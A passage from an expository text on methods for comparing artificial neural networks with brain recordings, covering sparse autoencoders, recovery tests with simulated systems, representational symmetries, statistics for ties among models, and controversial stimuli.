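Comparing one network with itself at different points in training avoids some of these problems, because the architecture and the number of features stay fixed. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, compared ten released copies of the language model OLMo-2 7B, saved after between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens of training. They used the same recordings of *The Little Prince*, averaged across the listeners in each language.

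The left hemisphere is dominant for language in most people, but early encoding studies found nearly equal scores for the two hemispheres. In OLMo-2, a left-hemisphere advantage appeared abruptly after about 10 billion training tokens. At about the same point, the model began to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" than to scrambled versions, and to write well-formed text. Its scores on arithmetic, balanced brackets, school science questions and common-sense reasoning improved at other times. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier compared the timing by fitting an S-shaped curve to each measure and checking where it rose and how steeply.

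The pattern also appeared in two Pythia models and in French and Chinese. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English text, and both its grammar and the asymmetry developed later in French and Chinese. This is the most persuasive result, because the two measures still moved together when their timing changed. The advantage appeared on the right in the cerebellum, where the language areas are mainly on the right.

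Two curves that rise together may share a cause, such as a general reorganisation of the model at that stage of training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also warn against concluding that grammar drives neural predictivity as a whole. Other work found that overall scores start to rise before grammatical ability does, and that changing a sentence's meaning affects scores more than changing its syntax. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's result therefore concerns the difference between the hemispheres. It has an advantage over a map of best layers, because lesion studies had established which hemisphere should score higher before anyone fitted a regression.

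### Separating features that share units

Even if single weights were reliable, they might be hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network stores more features than it has units. It can do this if most features are absent from most inputs, because features that rarely occur together can share units without much interference.

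Suppose a network has two units and four features, only one of which is present in any image. It represents the features as the activations $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A neuron responds 1 to the first feature and 0 to the others. If the features are equally common, the best linear prediction of its response is $0.25+0.5x_1$, where $x_1$ is the first unit's activation. This gives 0.75 for the first feature, −0.25 for the second and 0.25 for the other two, so it explains only 67% of the variance, although the network distinguishes all four features.

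A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo such packing. It turns the activations $x$ into a longer list $z$, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$, which encourages each entry of $z$ to represent something that recurs across inputs. In the example, an autoencoder with four entries and $k=1$ could recover the four features exactly, and a linear regression on them would explain all of the neuron's variance.

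The autoencoder's TopK step is nonlinear, however, so adding an autoencoder makes the mapping more flexible. Some of the gain could come from features that the autoencoder constructs and the network doesn't use. Training the autoencoder without brain data prevents it from fitting the recordings, but doesn't guarantee that the network uses its features.

#### Vision networks and voxels

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) tests whether superposition lowers similarity scores. Its theory predicts a large effect for strict measures. If each unit in one network carries a single feature and each unit in another mixes three equally, the best matching pairs correlate at only $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, even though both networks carry the same features.

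In the first experiment, pairs of small networks learned to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks that started from different random weights packed the same features into their units differently. Replacing the units with autoencoder features sharply raised the soft-matching score for networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, probably because the two networks in each 8-unit pair had stored different features.

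They then predicted fMRI responses to photographs in the higher ventral stream of four people who had each seen 10,000 images three times. Replacing the original units with autoencoder features raised ridge regression scores by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. These figures come from one person, and the other three showed similar patterns.

As a control, Longon and colleagues used autoencoders with the same design but random weights. This tests whether a longer, sparser list of predictors is enough to raise the score, but not whether training the autoencoder created new features, a possibility they acknowledge. Training an autoencoder on the activations of an untrained network would help to test that. The original features were also a limited baseline because, for ResNet50, they came only from the central position of the image. A fuller set might leave less room for improvement.

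Autoencoder features did not always improve the results. In comparisons between two copies of ResNet50, they lowered the soft-matching score at a middle layer and raised it at a late one. Using them as both predictors and targets in a regression usually made predictions worse, which Longon and colleagues attribute to the combined reconstruction errors of the two autoencoders.

#### Finding which features predict speech and language areas

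Sparse features can also show which parts of a representation produce a score. Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, studied ECoG recordings from people listening to a story. When they analysed a language model's original dimensions, the same ones seemed to matter across brain areas and moments. They then combined a sparse autoencoder with lasso regression and found distinct sets of features for the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and for the periods before and after a word began. This suggests that the original dimensions hid these differences because each one mixes several features. But lasso can choose arbitrarily between correlated features, so two areas with identical tuning could also get different sets. The separation is convincing only if refitting the regression on other parts of the story selects the same features.

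In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) identify language model features that predict each voxel's response to sentences. Eight people heard 200 sentences three times each during fMRI. For each voxel, the researchers used lasso to choose from about 32,000 features of an autoencoder trained on a layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They then used ridge regression to predict the voxel's response from the chosen features and the sentence's average surprisal. About 18 features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the model's original activations.

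As controls, the team used features mismatched with the sentences, which did worse than the real ones, and a baseline with surprisal alone, which showed how much the features added. The features added nothing significant in voxels that respond more to difficult sentences, but they added a lot in voxels that respond more to abstract or to concrete meanings. For example, a feature for places and scenes was selected in 156 of 160 voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, and its sign indicated that scenery lowers the response.

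This consistency makes it unlikely that lasso was choosing at random. But everyone heard the same 200 sentences, so if scenery happened to correlate with some other property in those sentences, lasso would select the same feature for every person. To rule this out, the experiment would need new sentences rather than more people.

The names given to features need checking too. Two of the most commonly selected features respond only to the first token of a text. Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over the tokens in a sentence, so the averages of these two are higher for sentences with fewer tokens. Since all the sentences had the same number of words, the two features indirectly measure how many rare words the tokenizer split into pieces. A researcher who knew only that they predicted responses in language areas might have looked for a meaning they don't have.

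The strongest evidence for the method came from voxels that responded reliably but were tuned to neither difficulty nor abstractness. Lepori and colleagues found a small group of these that shared ten features, mostly related to people, and searched for the same profile in 1,490 other voxels without using their location. In the five participants with enough matches, 143 of 178 matching voxels fell within a left temporoparietal region associated with reasoning about other people's minds, compared with 23% of the other well-predicted voxels. The profile did not clearly appear in the remaining three participants, and the team did not run a separate test to locate this region in each person.

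Prediction also relied mostly on the autoencoder's 128 most general features, which make up 0.4% of the total. Lepori and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a deeper correspondence between brains and language models than a score can establish. But they acknowledge that the result may instead arise because each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, which could leave only broad features in the signal.

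Gallant Lab's *Disentangling Superpositions* (2025) also reports that sparse features derived from word vectors predicted as accurately as the original vectors and were easier to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* found that features related to meaning reached 94% of the best encoding performance. The regions where different kinds of feature predicted best agreed with expectations from three earlier research programmes, with a rank correlation of 0.72. These expectations were set in advance, so the agreement is better evidence than labels chosen after seeing the map.

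The feature fallacy is also less of a problem with sparse regression, because a penalty on the absolute size of the weights depends on how the features are rotated. A voxel that follows a single feature needs one weight if that feature is in the set, but two if the set contains only blends of it with another. Fitting a voxel with few features is therefore some evidence for a particular set. That evidence is limited because autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, and even the best available sparse set may not match the brain's own features.

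These methods still describe only the features that help to predict the brain. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* instead learns one set of sparse features from brain responses and model activations together, and labels each as shared, specific to the brain or specific to the model. Like mapping in both directions, this takes account of what the network has and the brain lacks. However, a shared feature will look specific to the model if the brain recordings are too noisy to reveal it.

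## Checking the method where the right answer is known

Researchers don't know which features a brain area really uses, so they usually can't tell when they have drawn the wrong conclusion from a score or a set of weights. A recovery test avoids this problem by replacing the brain with a system whose workings they know. They record its activity, run the usual comparison against several candidate models, and check whether the right one scores best. Thobani and colleagues used a simulated population in a similar way to choose a transform class.

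Failing a test with a known answer is more informative than passing it. The known system is usually cleaner than a brain, and the correct model is among the candidates, which is rarely true in a real experiment. A method that picks the wrong model under these conditions is unlikely to do better on real recordings.

### Networks in place of the brain

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) starts from the observation that very different networks get almost the same Brain-Score. Across a set of convolutional networks and transformers, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016 in IT and 0.023 in V4. Either the networks are about equally good models of these areas, or the method can't distinguish between them.

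To find out, they replaced the macaque recordings with the activations of six image-recognition networks, one at a time. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, CORnet-S adds recurrent connections, ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternately combines information across image patches and across features. They sampled 3,000 units from each layer of the network standing in for the brain and treated them as recording sites. They then tested how well all six architectures predicted these units' responses to 3,200 of the object images used in Brain-Score. The candidate with the same architecture as the stand-in was trained from different starting weights, except for the Mixer, where it was an exact duplicate.

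With ridge regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong one did. At some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest, so a researcher would have concluded that the system had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. The mistake is realistic, because an earlier study had argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly on the grounds that recurrent networks predicted it better. With CKA, the right architecture scored highest for every network tested, though sometimes narrowly, and the margin was wider with all the units in a layer.

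Some of the regression's errors may come from the mapping, since even a linear map between two copies of the same network is imperfect. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If a perfect match scores no higher than AlexNet does on the brain recordings, a better model of the brain has little room to improve on that score.

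#### Stimuli and noise

To test whether the choice of images matters, Han and colleagues used an identifiability index:

$$\frac{s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{true}}+\bar s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the right architecture and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the others. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give an index of 0.14. The index was higher for photographs and rendered objects than for the texture and noise images that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2, even in the early layers, which are supposed to correspond to those areas. Photographs collected from the web gave an index at least as high as ImageNet photographs did, although the networks had trained on ImageNet.

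The texture and noise set had only 135 images, while each of the other sets had at least 3,000, so the index may reflect the number of images as much as their kind. The index can also be positive when a wrong model scores highest. If the right model scores 0.70, one wrong model scores 0.75 and the other four score 0.50 each, the index is 0.12.

Han and colleagues deliberately left out noise, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to what we should expect from recordings. With fMRI, averaging within voxels can cause further errors in the analysis, as it did in Schütt and colleagues' simulations.

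#### Families instead of exact matches

No candidate matches the brain exactly, so a more realistic test is whether the method can identify the right family of models. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three stand-ins for the brain (VGG13, ResNet34 and the transformer ViT-L/16), this time leaving the stand-in's own architecture out of the candidates. With regression, the two families did not differ significantly at three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of ViT-L/16. With CKA, they did not differ significantly at one, seven and seven layers, respectively. Scores varied so much within each family that the conclusion could depend on which models a researcher included. A comparison of two transformers with two convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence that one family is more brain-like.

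### A simulated zebrafish

Image-recognition networks are poor models of a nervous system. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) instead used a detailed simulation of a larval zebrafish. The simulated fish has a body, swims in virtual water and turns to follow moving stripes, as real larvae do. Its circuit has 36 units in three groups, and the team knew every connection. The early pretectum receives motion signals from the eyes, the late pretectum combines them, and a group of command neurons controls swimming and turning.

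The models in this experiment had to predict the activity of all 36 units over the next 256 milliseconds, one millisecond at a time, from the current activity, the visual input and whether the fish was swimming. The experiment involved no network trained on a separate task and no mapping model. The team used three of the four motion patterns in the data for fitting and ordinary testing, and kept the fourth to test whether a model would generalise.

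The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote the candidate models as computer programs. At each step, a search algorithm chose an existing program, Gemini rewrote it, and the team's software trained the new program and scored it on validation data from the three familiar patterns. Each search could produce up to 500 programs.

The best program from an unconstrained search had an average error of 0.00005 on the familiar patterns, where activity ranges from 0 to 1, far better than standard forecasting methods. On the fourth pattern, which was unseen, its error was 0.14, about 2,800 times as large. The prompt included a warning that the final test would use unseen visual patterns, but the search kept whichever programs did best on familiar ones. Most of the 50 best-scoring programs generalised better than the winner, with a median error of 0.008 on the unseen pattern.

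The program had not found the circuit's mechanism either. The team measured how strongly each unit's next value depended on every other unit's current value, in both the program and the true circuit. In the true circuit, the early pretectum drives the late pretectum. The program mostly missed these links and relied on connections within the late pretectum that the true circuit doesn't have.

#### What the wiring diagram added

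In a second search, the prompt also described which connections exist. The best program had an error of 0.00001 on familiar patterns and 0.00027 on the new one, and the error in the connection strengths fell from 8.33 to 0.26. It also reproduced how activity dies away after a disturbance, which the first program got wrong. The 50 best programs from each search showed the same contrast, so the improvement does not depend on a single program.

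Some of what the program recovered was already in the prompt. The prompt stated that late pretectal units depend only on current early pretectal activity, so the program did not have to discover this to avoid adding false connections among the late units. The prompt also specified which visual signal drives each early unit and that swimming changes how those units update. But it didn't include the sign or strength of any connection, and the program got both largely right for the links from early to late pretectum. This is good evidence that a wiring diagram can narrow the search to the right mechanism, at least when a researcher can observe every unit without noise. Lueckmann and colleagues leave noisy and partial recordings to future work.

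The team also ran the true circuit without its visual input, and it predicted worse than repeating the last observed activity. Without input, the circuit's activity decays to rest, whereas the moving stripes had kept the recorded activity going. A correct model of a brain area could therefore predict worse than a crude one if the researcher leaves out an input that the area depends on.

### Same outputs, different representations

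Both experiments involve models that differ in how they are built. A harder problem for the method is that networks can give the same outputs while representing their inputs differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for the simplest networks with a hidden layer:

$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h$$

where $x$ is the input, $h$ the hidden activity and $\hat y$ the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activity to $Qh$ and leaves the output the same. The hidden layer can also carry information that the output ignores, which causes more trouble for regression because no linear map can undo it.

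Suppose the input has two unrelated properties, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with equal variance. Network A outputs $x_1$ and has one hidden unit, which carries $x_1$. Network B also outputs $x_1$ but has a second hidden unit, which carries $x_2$ and has zero weight to the output. Network C outputs $x_2$ and has one hidden unit, which carries $x_2$. A regression from B's hidden activity predicts C's perfectly, although their outputs differ. A regression from A's hidden activity predicts only half of the variance in B's, although their outputs are identical.

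Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Prediction scores were slightly higher between networks that computed the same function, but they depended mainly on whether the predicting network kept information that its task didn't need. RSA scores, by contrast, drifted unpredictably in networks free to keep such information, because the weights could change while the outputs on the training data stayed the same. In one demonstration, a network placed every item correctly in a hierarchy even though its hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant.

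#### When the task does fix the representation

Some constraints remove this freedom. Take a network with a single hidden unit, an input weight of $a$ and an output weight of $1/a$, so that the output always equals the input. If each weight fluctuates with variance $\sigma^2$, the output error has a variance of about

$$\sigma^2\left(a^2+\frac{1}{a^2}\right)x^2$$

This is $2\sigma^2x^2$ for $a=1$ and about $9.1\sigma^2x^2$ for $a=3$, so the error from weight noise is lowest at a particular scale. B's unused unit also adds error, because noise in a weight would let $x_2$ leak into the output. Braun and colleagues proved that, in these linear networks, minimising the error from weight noise completely determines the similarities between hidden representations. Minimising the error from input noise doesn't do this, and neither does performing well on new data.

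Synapses in real brains fluctuate, so brains may be under this kind of pressure. Networks trained from small random weights also tended towards representations that reflect the task. This is a plausible reason why trained networks and brains resemble each other more than the mathematics requires. If so, the resemblance would depend on how both systems learned, and computing the same function would not be enough to produce a high score.

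In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended the result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of weight changes that preserve the output can affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. In their example, similarity tables were nearly uncorrelated between networks that computed exactly the same function, but highly correlated between networks that computed different functions. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute the same function restores a unique geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

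### A walk through weight space

These results show that alternative representations exist, but not whether they are within reach of a large network that someone has already trained. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, built a method for finding them. It starts from a trained network with weights $\theta_0$ and measures how far a changed network's outputs have moved:

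$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2,\qquad L(\theta_0+\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, and $\delta$ is a small change to the weights. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply $L$ rises in each direction. Changing the weights along directions where its eigenvalues are close to zero has almost no effect on the output.

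A network with one hidden unit again illustrates the walk. Its output is $w_1w_2x$, and both weights start at 1. Raising both weights changes the output, but raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount barely does, so this second direction is flat. A step of 0.1 along it gives weights of 1.1 and 0.9, whose product is 0.99. The method corrects this error with a few steps of ordinary training towards the original outputs, which raises both weights slightly until their product is 1 again. The hidden unit now responds about 10% more strongly, but the network's output is the same as at the start. The flat direction changes along the way, so the method has to recompute it before going further.

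In large networks, a researcher can steer the walk towards a goal, such as lower similarity to the original representation. The method computes the direction that best serves the goal and suppresses the parts of it that would change the output. Huang and colleagues did this with a vision transformer of 22 million weights. Changing the size of the weights by 1.3% made its representations less similar to the original's, as measured by CKA, than an untrained network's are. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Random weight changes that reduced accuracy by as much left CKA above 0.98, so the loss of accuracy doesn't explain the drop in similarity.

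#### Moving a Brain-Score

Huang and colleagues then steered towards better or worse predictions of the macaque IT recordings in Brain-Score. They guided the walk with a ridge regression on 64 principal components, because the official partial least squares procedure is hard to differentiate, but reported the official score at each end.

The score of the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a transformer with 86 million weights, ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, while its top choice of category stayed the same on at least 94% of images. That range of 0.101 is wider than the 0.074 spanned by the seven architectures that the team put through the same procedure.

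This comparison uses the sites and images that guided the walk, so part of the change is overfitting to those recordings. On sites and images not used to guide the walk, the range fell to 0.039, about half the spread between architectures. A gap of 0.04 between two architectures could therefore come from the particular weights each one ended up with, but this result does not show that a gap of 0.07 could. A smaller transformer moved from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images, so the size of the effect may differ between networks.

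The outputs also match only approximately, and only on the kinds of image the team checked. In small recurrent networks trained on a memory task, some of the altered networks failed before the original when the inputs became unusually weak or rare. Networks that seem to compute the same function may therefore differ on inputs outside the tested range.

*The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* reports a contrasting result from more than 60 large vision models, trained with an added reward or penalty for resembling a reference such as brain responses. Models trained to resemble the reference as little as possible did worse at their task. The penalty may have interfered with learning, whereas Huang and colleagues altered networks that had already learned. The two results are compatible if good solutions unlike the brain exist but are hard to reach by training. A similarity score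 would then be some evidence about which solutions ordinary training tends to find, even though what a network computes doesn't determine its score.

### From "predicts the brain" to "works like the brain"

These experiments bear on an argument that many papers leave implicit. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, write it out formally. Let $P$ be the statement that a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, and $Q$ the statement that the model does what humans do. The argument is then:

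1. If $P$, then $Q$.
2. $P$.
3. Therefore, $Q$.

The argument is valid, so any fault must be in its premises. Guest and Martin reject the first premise because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A clockwork clock and a digital clock can show the same time on identical faces, but taking one apart does not show how the other works.

They also argue that researchers don't really believe the premise. If it were true, a model that doesn't do what humans do could not correlate with human data. Yet when networks misclassify adversarial images that people recognise easily, researchers say the network needs better training or an extra mechanism, not that its correlations with human data have disappeared. Researchers therefore apply the premise only when it favours the model.

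Guest and Martin think the defensible premise is the reverse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. Inferring the mechanism from the correlation is then the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Strictly, the premise only allows a researcher to reject models that fail to predict the data. Even that requires further assumptions, since the true zebrafish circuit failed to predict its own activity when it lacked visual input.

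#### A score as evidence

A deductive fallacy can still be a reasonable inductive inference. A doctor who infers an illness from its symptoms reasons in the same form, and so does anyone who infers the best explanation of some evidence, as Guest and Martin acknowledge. Whether the inference is any good depends on how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

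$$\frac{\Pr(Q\mid P)}{\Pr(\text{not }Q\mid P)}=\frac{\Pr(P\mid Q)}{\Pr(P\mid \text{not }Q)}\times\frac{\Pr(Q)}{\Pr(\text{not }Q)}$$

Suppose a comparison includes six equally plausible models, and model A wins, meaning it gets the highest score, 80% of the time when it is the right one and 10% of the time when any of the others is. A win then raises the probability that A is right from 17% to 62%. If A instead won 40% of the time when another model was right, as a network with very rich features might, a win would raise the probability only to 29%.

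On this view, a score supports a model to the extent that rival models would have scored worse. Yamins and colleagues showed that their network predicted IT about twice as well as earlier models did, which was evidence against those models. A similar score today is much weaker evidence for one trained network over another, because dozens of them score almost the same.

The calculation assumes that one of the candidates is right, and Guest and Martin's objection is strongest against this assumption. They point out that inference to the best explanation works only if there are good explanations to choose from, and that neuroscience may not have any yet. If all six candidates are wrong, the winner may be the one with the most useful predictors. The result would then support only a weaker conclusion, for example that trained networks share more with IT than edge filters do.

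### How to run a recovery test

A recovery test can estimate the two probabilities in the calculation, $\Pr(P\mid Q)$ and $\Pr(P\mid\text{not }Q)$, for a particular experiment. The procedure below combines features of the studies above and takes little effort compared with collecting brain data.

1. Decide what the comparison is supposed to settle, such as whether IT is closer to a recurrent network or to one without recurrence, and list the candidates. Include several members of each family, since Han and colleagues found large differences within families.

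2. Choose one candidate to play the brain, and train a fresh copy of it from different starting weights. An exact duplicate makes the test too easy. For behaviour, *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) first fits 20 networks to human judgements, then uses each fitted network to simulate the judges. The fitted versions serve only to generate the data.

3. Make the simulated recordings as poor as the real ones. Use the same stimuli, the same number of recording units and the same averaging within voxels, and add noise until the reliability matches. If the real averaged responses have a reliability of 0.67, the noise variance should be half the signal variance. For fMRI or ECoG, the noise should also drift slowly, because independent noise would hide problems with the data split. For behaviour, draw choices at random from the simulated judge's probabilities.

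4. Run the planned analysis without changing anything, including how it chooses the layer, the penalty and the noise ceiling. A test of the regression alone would miss errors that come from the other steps.

5. Repeat this many times with fresh noise and a fresh sample of units, and let every candidate take a turn as the brain. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* defines recovery accuracy as the share of simulations in which the network that generated the data gets the highest test accuracy. With six candidates, guessing would give 17%. Also count how often each candidate wins when it is wrong, because a network that wins against every stand-in is a poor guide to any of them.

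6. Remove the right architecture from the candidates and check whether the winner at least comes from the right family. Then repeat the comparison with several trained copies of each candidate. If the scores of two copies differ by as much as the scores of two architectures, the real comparison can't separate the architectures.

7. Find the smallest gap in score at which the winner was right in, say, 95% of the simulations, and fix it as the threshold before looking at the real scores. If the real gap is smaller, report a tie. If even the largest gaps in the simulations are unreliable, change the experiment before collecting data, starting with the number of repeats and the choice of stimuli.

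## Telling apart models that score equally well

Researchers who set such a threshold in advance will often have to report a tie, as with the nine architectures that Storrs and colleagues compared in human IT. According to Höfling and colleagues, a large 2024 survey of vision networks by Conwell and colleagues showed that vastly different architectures can reach similar scores, and that the variety of images a network had trained on (its "visual diet") had the most consistent influence on its score.

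Chen and Bonner (2025) offer an explanation for why different networks score equally well in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training images, and found that the networks had learned a common set. The dimensions that best matched fMRI recordings were the ones that most networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions barely changed its RSA match with the brain. If most of a score comes from features that nearly every network learns, networks will score equally well on ordinary images however much they differ in other ways.

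### A tie among 47 vision models

Höfling and colleagues' comparison of models with the brain responses of the ten people who watched short videos shows how such a tie arises. Of their 47 models, 26 came from a collection of networks that have the same architecture and were trained on the same four million indoor scenes, but each for a different task. The others included networks trained to name objects, recognise actions, match pictures with captions, reconstruct scenes in three dimensions, or predict missing parts of a video. For each model and brain area, the team used the training videos to choose the best layer, then scored that layer on 102 test videos, which each person had seen ten times.

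V-JEPA 2, a family of video-prediction models, scored highest overall. Two versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and the three-dimensional model VGGT came close, even though these models all differ in training data and objective.

The team bootstrapped the ten participants to get a 95% interval for the best model's average score, and counted any other model whose average fell inside the interval as "effectively equivalent". Most areas had several equivalent models.

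Regression could not have separated the leading models much further, because the best had already reached the pairwise brain-to-brain score in almost every area. RSA left more room to separate them, since the top V-JEPA 2 model reached 86% of the brain-to-brain score in V6, a dorsal stream area, but only 30% in the fusiform face complex.

### The statistics of a fair comparison

The rule for equivalence can miss real differences. Suppose model A's scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.06. With ten people, the 95% interval for its average extends about 0.04 on either side. If model B scores exactly 0.01 lower than A in every person, the two models count as equivalent under the rule. But if they were equally good, A would score higher in all ten people only about once in 1,000 experiments. A fair test therefore computes the difference between the models within each person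 and resamples those differences.

The rule also resamples people but keeps the 102 videos fixed, so A may lead only because of those particular videos, and the difference might not hold for others. As with RSA, the solution is to resample the stimuli too, using Schütt and colleagues' correction. For films or stories, that means resampling whole clips or stories.

To claim that two models are tied, a researcher needs to state beforehand the margin within which a difference is negligible. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because experiments with fewer people usually detect fewer differences. If the margin is 0.03 and the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.02, the models are tied. If the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.08, the experiment is inconclusive. The difference in score between two separately trained copies of the same network is a sensible guide to the margin.

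Comparing many models also raises the risk of false findings. Forty-seven models form 1,081 pairs, so if all were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still find about 54 differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. The Holm-Bonferroni version can detect more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni counts only the first as significant, while Holm-Bonferroni counts all three. Both limit the chance of even one false finding. False discovery rate methods instead limit the expected share of false findings among the results counted as significant, so they suit a broad screen better than a claim about one particular pair.

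Comparing every model only with the winner reduces the number of tests to 46, but the winner probably came first partly by luck. A better approach is to repeat the whole ranking in each bootstrap sample and count how often each model comes first. The paper can then report groups, such as four leading models in no particular order, instead of ranks from 1 to 47.

### Asking more of the same recordings

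Better statistics can detect smaller differences in a score, but the score may still measure only what the networks have in common. Two recent methods extract other information from recordings researchers may already have.

#### Relations between areas

Höfling and colleagues start from the idea that a good model of V1 should predict V1 well and higher areas less well, as V1 itself does. Their alignment pattern analysis tests this in four steps.

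1. Take one person's activity in an area, such as V1, and compute how well it matches each of 19 visual areas in another person. The resulting list of 19 scores is V1's alignment pattern.
2. For each person, average the patterns from all pairs of other people to get a reference.
3. Compute the same list with a model layer in place of the first person's V1.
4. Correlate the model's list with the reference.

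Suppose, with invented scores for three areas, that two models match V1 equally well:

| Predictor | Score in V1 | Score in V4 | Score in the fusiform face complex | Correlation with V1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 of other people | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.50 |

An ordinary benchmark for V1 would call this a tie, but only model A resembles V1 more than it resembles the other areas.

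In the real recordings, the patterns were very consistent across people and differed between areas. They also resembled the density of nerve-fibre connections between areas, measured in 1,065 other people, though the resemblance was above chance in only six of the 19 areas. No model matched the patterns as closely as people matched one another. The V-JEPA models, which had the best ordinary scores, matched the patterns of most areas poorly. Requiring a model to be equivalent to the best on both measures greatly reduced the number of candidates in most areas and ruled out V-JEPA in most of them.

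The correlation ignores how high the scores are and how much they vary. In the example, a model with scores of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45 would get a correlation of 0.87, although it hardly distinguishes the areas, so the patterns are worth plotting as well as correlating. The analysis also assumes that a single layer should correspond to a single area. A network that spread V1's features over several layers would do badly even if it contained all those features.

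#### Which response patterns a model recovers

The second method works within one area, and Nakamura and colleagues used it to compare models that predict equally well. They split the repeated responses to each image into two halves and fitted a regression to predict one half from the other using only a few patterns across voxels. They then averaged over many random splits to get patterns $u_j$, each with a weight $\omega_j$ for how consistently it recurred.

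They then predicted the area's responses from a model. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular patterns of unit length that together span the predictions, the coverage of pattern $j$ and the weighted coverage of the first $k$ patterns are

$$c_j=\lVert Q^\top u_j\rVert^2,\qquad C_k=\frac{\sum_{j\le k}\omega_j c_j}{\sum_{j\le k}\omega_j}$$

Suppose an area has two voxels that respond to unrelated properties and have equal variance. Each voxel is one pattern, and the first has a weight of 1 and the second 0.5. Model A predicts the first voxel perfectly and the second not at all, while Model B explains half the variance of each. Both models explain 50% of the variance overall, but A covers only the first pattern, so its $C_2$ is 0.67, while B covers both and has a $C_2$ of 1.

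Nakamura and colleagues found 29 cases in which a trained network and an untrained one of the same architecture predicted an area with accuracies within 0.01 of each other. They averaged $C_k$ over the first ten values of $k$ for each network and compared the gap between the two networks with the gaps between human brains that predicted equally well. In 23 cases, the gap between the networks was larger than 90% of the gaps between brains, and in 21 of these the trained network had better coverage. The average gap between the networks was 0.149, while their average difference in accuracy was 0.0024.

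This is clear evidence that equally accurate models can make different predictions, but trained and untrained networks are easy to tell apart. Coverage should be reported with accuracy, because Model B gets full coverage while leaving half the variance unexplained. The team validated the method only in early and intermediate visual areas, and it requires repeated presentations.

### Stimuli on which the models disagree

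Networks trained on the same kind of images will mostly agree about new images of that kind. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial Stimuli*, give the example of a network that tells pets and wild animals apart by the type of camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network would match people's answers on ordinary photographs and fail only on a picture that broke this link, such as a phone photograph of a lion.

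#### Controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues searched for images that one model assigns to class $a$ and another to class $b$. Their score for an image is

$$c=\min\{\,p_A(a),\;1-p_A(b),\;p_B(b),\;1-p_B(a)\,\}$$

where $p_A(a)$ is the probability that model A gives to class $a$. Suppose A gives 0.9 to the digit 7 and 0.1 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.2 to 7. The score is 0.8. If B also gave 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 3, it would be 0.1. Starting from random noise, the team changed the image in small steps that raised the score, and accepted the result if it reached 0.75.

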